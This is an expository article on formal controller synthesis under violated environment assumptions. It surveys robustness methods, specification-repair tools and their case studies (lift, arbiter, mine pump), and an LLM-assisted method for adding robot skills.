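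When a controller cannot meet every guarantee, the aim is to limit the damage. Suppose a controller must grant each of two requests immediately but never both at once, and the specification assumes that the requests never coincide. If they do, the controller has to refuse one, but it should not ignore all later requests. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) extends the RATSY tool to ensure that finitely many violations of step-by-step assumptions cause only finitely many violations of step-by-step guarantees. The tool adds this condition to the usual one about "infinitely often" goals and solves the resulting game. The controller cannot know which violation will be the last, so it must always return to correct behavior, but the condition does not limit how many requests it may ignore first.

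Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, use a version of LTL with five truth values instead of two. For □p, the values are:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p is true at every step |
| 0111 | p is false at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p is true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | p is true at least once, but only finitely often |
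| 0000 | p is never true |

The implication from □p to □q is fully satisfied if the value of □q is at least as high as the value of □p. For example, let p be "the bus is unlocked" and q be "there is at most one grant". If the bus locks only finitely often, the arbiter must give double grants only finitely often for the implication to be fully satisfied.

This proportionality is coarse, because one lock and a billion locks both give the value 0111. After one lock, a million double grants are acceptable, even though a lock doesn't justify any. A monitor also cannot determine from a finite run whether the value will be 0111, 0011 or 0001.

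An ordinary strategy guarantees the best value possible against a hostile environment, but it may do no better when the environment is less hostile. Nayak and colleagues therefore compute adaptive strategies, which detect when the environment has made a less harmful move than it could have and then aim for a higher value. Computing them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as ordinary LTL synthesis does.

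When an assumption concerns a measured quantity, the degree of a violation can be a number. *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise control that assumes network delays of at most 100 milliseconds. It guarantees that a collision is always at least 3 seconds away, and that the gap to the car in front keeps returning to 20 meters or less. If the delay is 100 + x milliseconds, a monitor reports a violation of degree x. The engineer writes a function, called a weakening operator, that converts x into a permitted increase y in the gap. The car may then fall back to 20 + y meters, but the 3-second rule stays in force. The engineer can therefore choose which guarantee to weaken, but only for kinds of violation that they foresaw.

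### Adapting the specification to what happened

A system can also change its specification after the environment violates an assumption. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes the trace of the violation and learns weaker assumptions that allow it. If the resulting specification is unrealizable, the tool weakens the guarantees too. It found a realizable specification in almost all of the paper's benchmarks.

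For the arbiter, it deleted both the assumption □a and the lock rule. The new arbiter can ignore locks altogether, although it could have met every guarantee by waiting for the bus to unlock. Georgescu and colleagues set out to avoid such losses by weakening formulas instead of deleting them. They use three operations:

| Operation | General form | Applied to □a |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the condition | □(p → q) becomes □((p ∧ c) → q) | □(r1 → a): the bus is unlocked whenever device 1 makes a request |
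| Add an alternative | □(p → q) becomes □(p → (q ∨ c)) | □(a ∨ ¬r1): the same formula, reached another way |
| Allow a delay | □(p → q) becomes □(p → ◇q) | □◇a: the bus is unlocked infinitely often |

The tool then works as follows:

1. Find the assumptions that the trace violates, and generate weaker versions that the trace satisfies.
2. Check each resulting specification. If any is realizable, keep all the guarantees and go to step 5.
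3. Otherwise, take the strongest new assumptions, compute counterstrategies, and extract finite runs in which the environment makes the controller break a guarantee.
4. Weaken the broken guarantees until they allow these runs, and check realizability again. If the specification is still unrealizable, return to step 3 with the new guarantees.
5. Discard inferior solutions and combine the rest.

The loop ends because a finite set of variables allows only finitely many different formulas of each type. In the worst case, the tool removes guarantees entirely.

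In step 5, Georgescu and colleagues treat a solution as inferior if another solution's assumptions and guarantees are both at least as strong, and at least one of the two is stronger. If neither set of guarantees implies the other, the tool keeps both solutions, because logic alone cannot show whether preventing a flood matters more than preventing an explosion.

### Five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues tested the tool on five small specifications, each with one violating trace. They compared it with a simpler method that deletes the violated assumptions and, where necessary, a minimal set of guarantees.

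| Case study | Unrealizable candidates | Realizable candidates | Different in meaning | Left after ranking | Final solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0 | 21 | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| Traffic light, two directions | 0 | 21 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Traffic light, one direction | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Arbiter | 285 | 546 | 308 | 6 | 1 |
| Mine pump | 809 | 3,762 | 1,218 | 17 | 1 |

The final solution always ranked above the simpler method's result. For the arbiter, it kept all four guarantees, while deletion lost the lock rule. But the researchers used their own ranking, and some of the higher-ranked specifications are worse than their ranking suggests.

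The lift's specification assumed that passengers never press all three buttons at once, but in the trace all three were on while the lift was at floor 1. Deleting the assumption leaves the specification realizable with every guarantee intact. The tool instead changes the assumption to allow all three buttons to be on only when the lift is at floor 1 and one further input is off, as in the trace. If all three are on at floor 2, a controller built from the tool's version no longer has to serve any passengers, while one built from the specification without the assumption still does. The tool's version nevertheless ranks higher because its assumptions are stronger.

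The mine pump's result is dangerous. The pump must run one step after high water and be off one step after methane, and the original assumption was that high water and methane never occur together. In the trace they did, while the pump was off. The new assumption is only that they never occur together while the pump is running. The paper's summary lists the guarantees as unchanged, but the printed solution also weakens the methane rule, so the pump may run one step after methane if methane and high water are both present at that step.

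Now suppose that the mine starts with neither, and that methane and high water arrive together at the next step. The controller has two options:

- **Leave the pump off.** The high water then requires the pump to run one step later. If the methane clears at that step, the exception does not apply, so the pump must also be off. The controller loses.
- **Start the pump immediately.** This makes the new assumption false, so the controller is released from its guarantees.

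The specification is realizable only because the second option exists. Any controller that meets the specification has to start the pump in methane, the danger the methane rule was meant to prevent. The realizability check cannot detect this, but a well-separation check would.

### Should the new assumptions be strong or weak?

The preference for strong assumptions reverses the usual advice. Georgescu and colleagues defend it on the grounds that later traces may violate the chosen assumption. Suppose the guarantees are achievable under assumption B or under assumption C, but not under anything weaker than both. If the tool chooses B and the next trace violates B but not C, the tool has to weaken B further and may lose a guarantee, even though C would have covered every trace so far. If it instead chooses a stronger assumption that implies both B and C, it can still weaken that assumption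 to either one later.

This trap exists only if each adaptation starts from the previous one. A tool that stored every trace and started again from the original specification could switch from B to C. The environment also breaks strong assumptions more often than weak ones, and each time it does, the controller's guarantees lapse until the next adaptation is ready.

The tool went through 4,571 candidates for the mine pump, even though it has only three variables. Georgescu and colleagues say their method is too slow to use during operation, and suggest preparing adaptations in advance for failures that engineers expect.

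A system can adapt during operation if it accepts the first repair it finds. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses Buckworth and colleagues' method to update a shield for a learned controller. In the mine pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*, controllers with this shield earned near-optimal rewards and complied fully with the specification, though full compliance is less impressive if the repair has already weakened the rules.

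### New skills for a robot

A tool can give the controller new outputs instead of weakening the guarantees. Meng and colleagues do this for robots whose outputs are skills, such as "move from x4 to x0 via x2". In the cup example, the robot must never bring an empty cup to x0. The cup empties while the robot is passing x2 on its way there, and none of the robot's skills lets it turn back.

*INPROVF* uses a language model to suggest the missing skill:

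1. The language model describes the robot's surroundings and its current controller in English.
2. Given this description, the task and the violation, it proposes new skills, each with a starting condition, intermediate states and a result.
3. A program checks the syntax, relaxes the violated assumption to allow the observed event, adds the skills and tests realizability.
4. If the specification is unrealizable, the program analyzes the counterstrategy and reports in English which safety rule a skill breaks or which goal the robot cannot reach. The language model then tries again, up to five times.

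One suitable skill for the cup takes the robot from x2 back to x4 via x1. The robot can then put the cup down and wait for someone to refill it.

Meng and colleagues tested the method three times on each of 12 violations, using OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024. It succeeded in 35 of 36 runs (97.22%). Without the English descriptions it succeeded in 55.56%, and without the feedback in 72.22%. In the small factory with the cup, repairs took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for an earlier method that didn't use a language model. In the three larger settings, the earlier method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When the researchers removed the limit for one violation, the earlier method ran for more than five hours and then ran out of memory.

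A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but cannot produce a false "realizable" verdict, because the checker tests every proposal. However, the checker does not check whether each skill's description is accurate. If the robot cannot actually drive from x2 to x4 via x1, the new specification contains another false assumption, this time about the robot.

### How much does this help in an open world?

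Nayak and colleagues doubt that anyone can model a reasonably complex environment exhaustively. If they are right, the environment will always do something else the model left out, and adapting the specification after each surprise will cover little beyond that surprise. For example, the specification for a one-direction traffic light assumed that a car drives off when the light is green, but in the trace a car stayed put while police were present. Under the new assumptions, a car need not drive off immediately if police are present. One trace cannot show whether the police caused the delay, and a car that breaks down will violate the specification again.

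Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues reply that if the guarantees are achievable only in certain environments, the system depends on being in one of them even when the specification leaves that assumption out. If the assumption is written down, a monitor can at least check it. Kang and colleagues add that writing a response to each violation makes designers think about violations in the first place.

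Both sides are partly right, and the balance depends on what share of surprises violate a written assumption that a monitor can check. None of these studies measured that share. Their traces were all designed to violate an assumption, so they include no surprises like methane in a mine that has no methane sensor. Detection can also come too late. If an arbiter has to decide on a grant before reading its inputs, it may already have given the grant when the lock begins, whereas an arbiter that reads its inputs first can withhold it.

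Adaptation can even make later failures harder to detect. Once □◇a replaces □a, no finite lock violates the assumption, so a monitor that checks only □◇a will never raise an alarm, even if the bus locks permanently. A monitor can check the adapted arbiter's second assumption, that the bus locks only when there are no requests or grants. But the arbiter does not need this assumption, and after the first lock during a request, it would no longer have to meet its guarantees.

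Engineers can avoid this trade-off by building the arbiter under one assumption and monitoring a stricter one. If they build the arbiter under □◇a alone, it keeps its guarantees through every finite lock. The monitor can check □a or a time limit, so the first unexpected lock raises an alarm while the arbiter still has to obey every rule.
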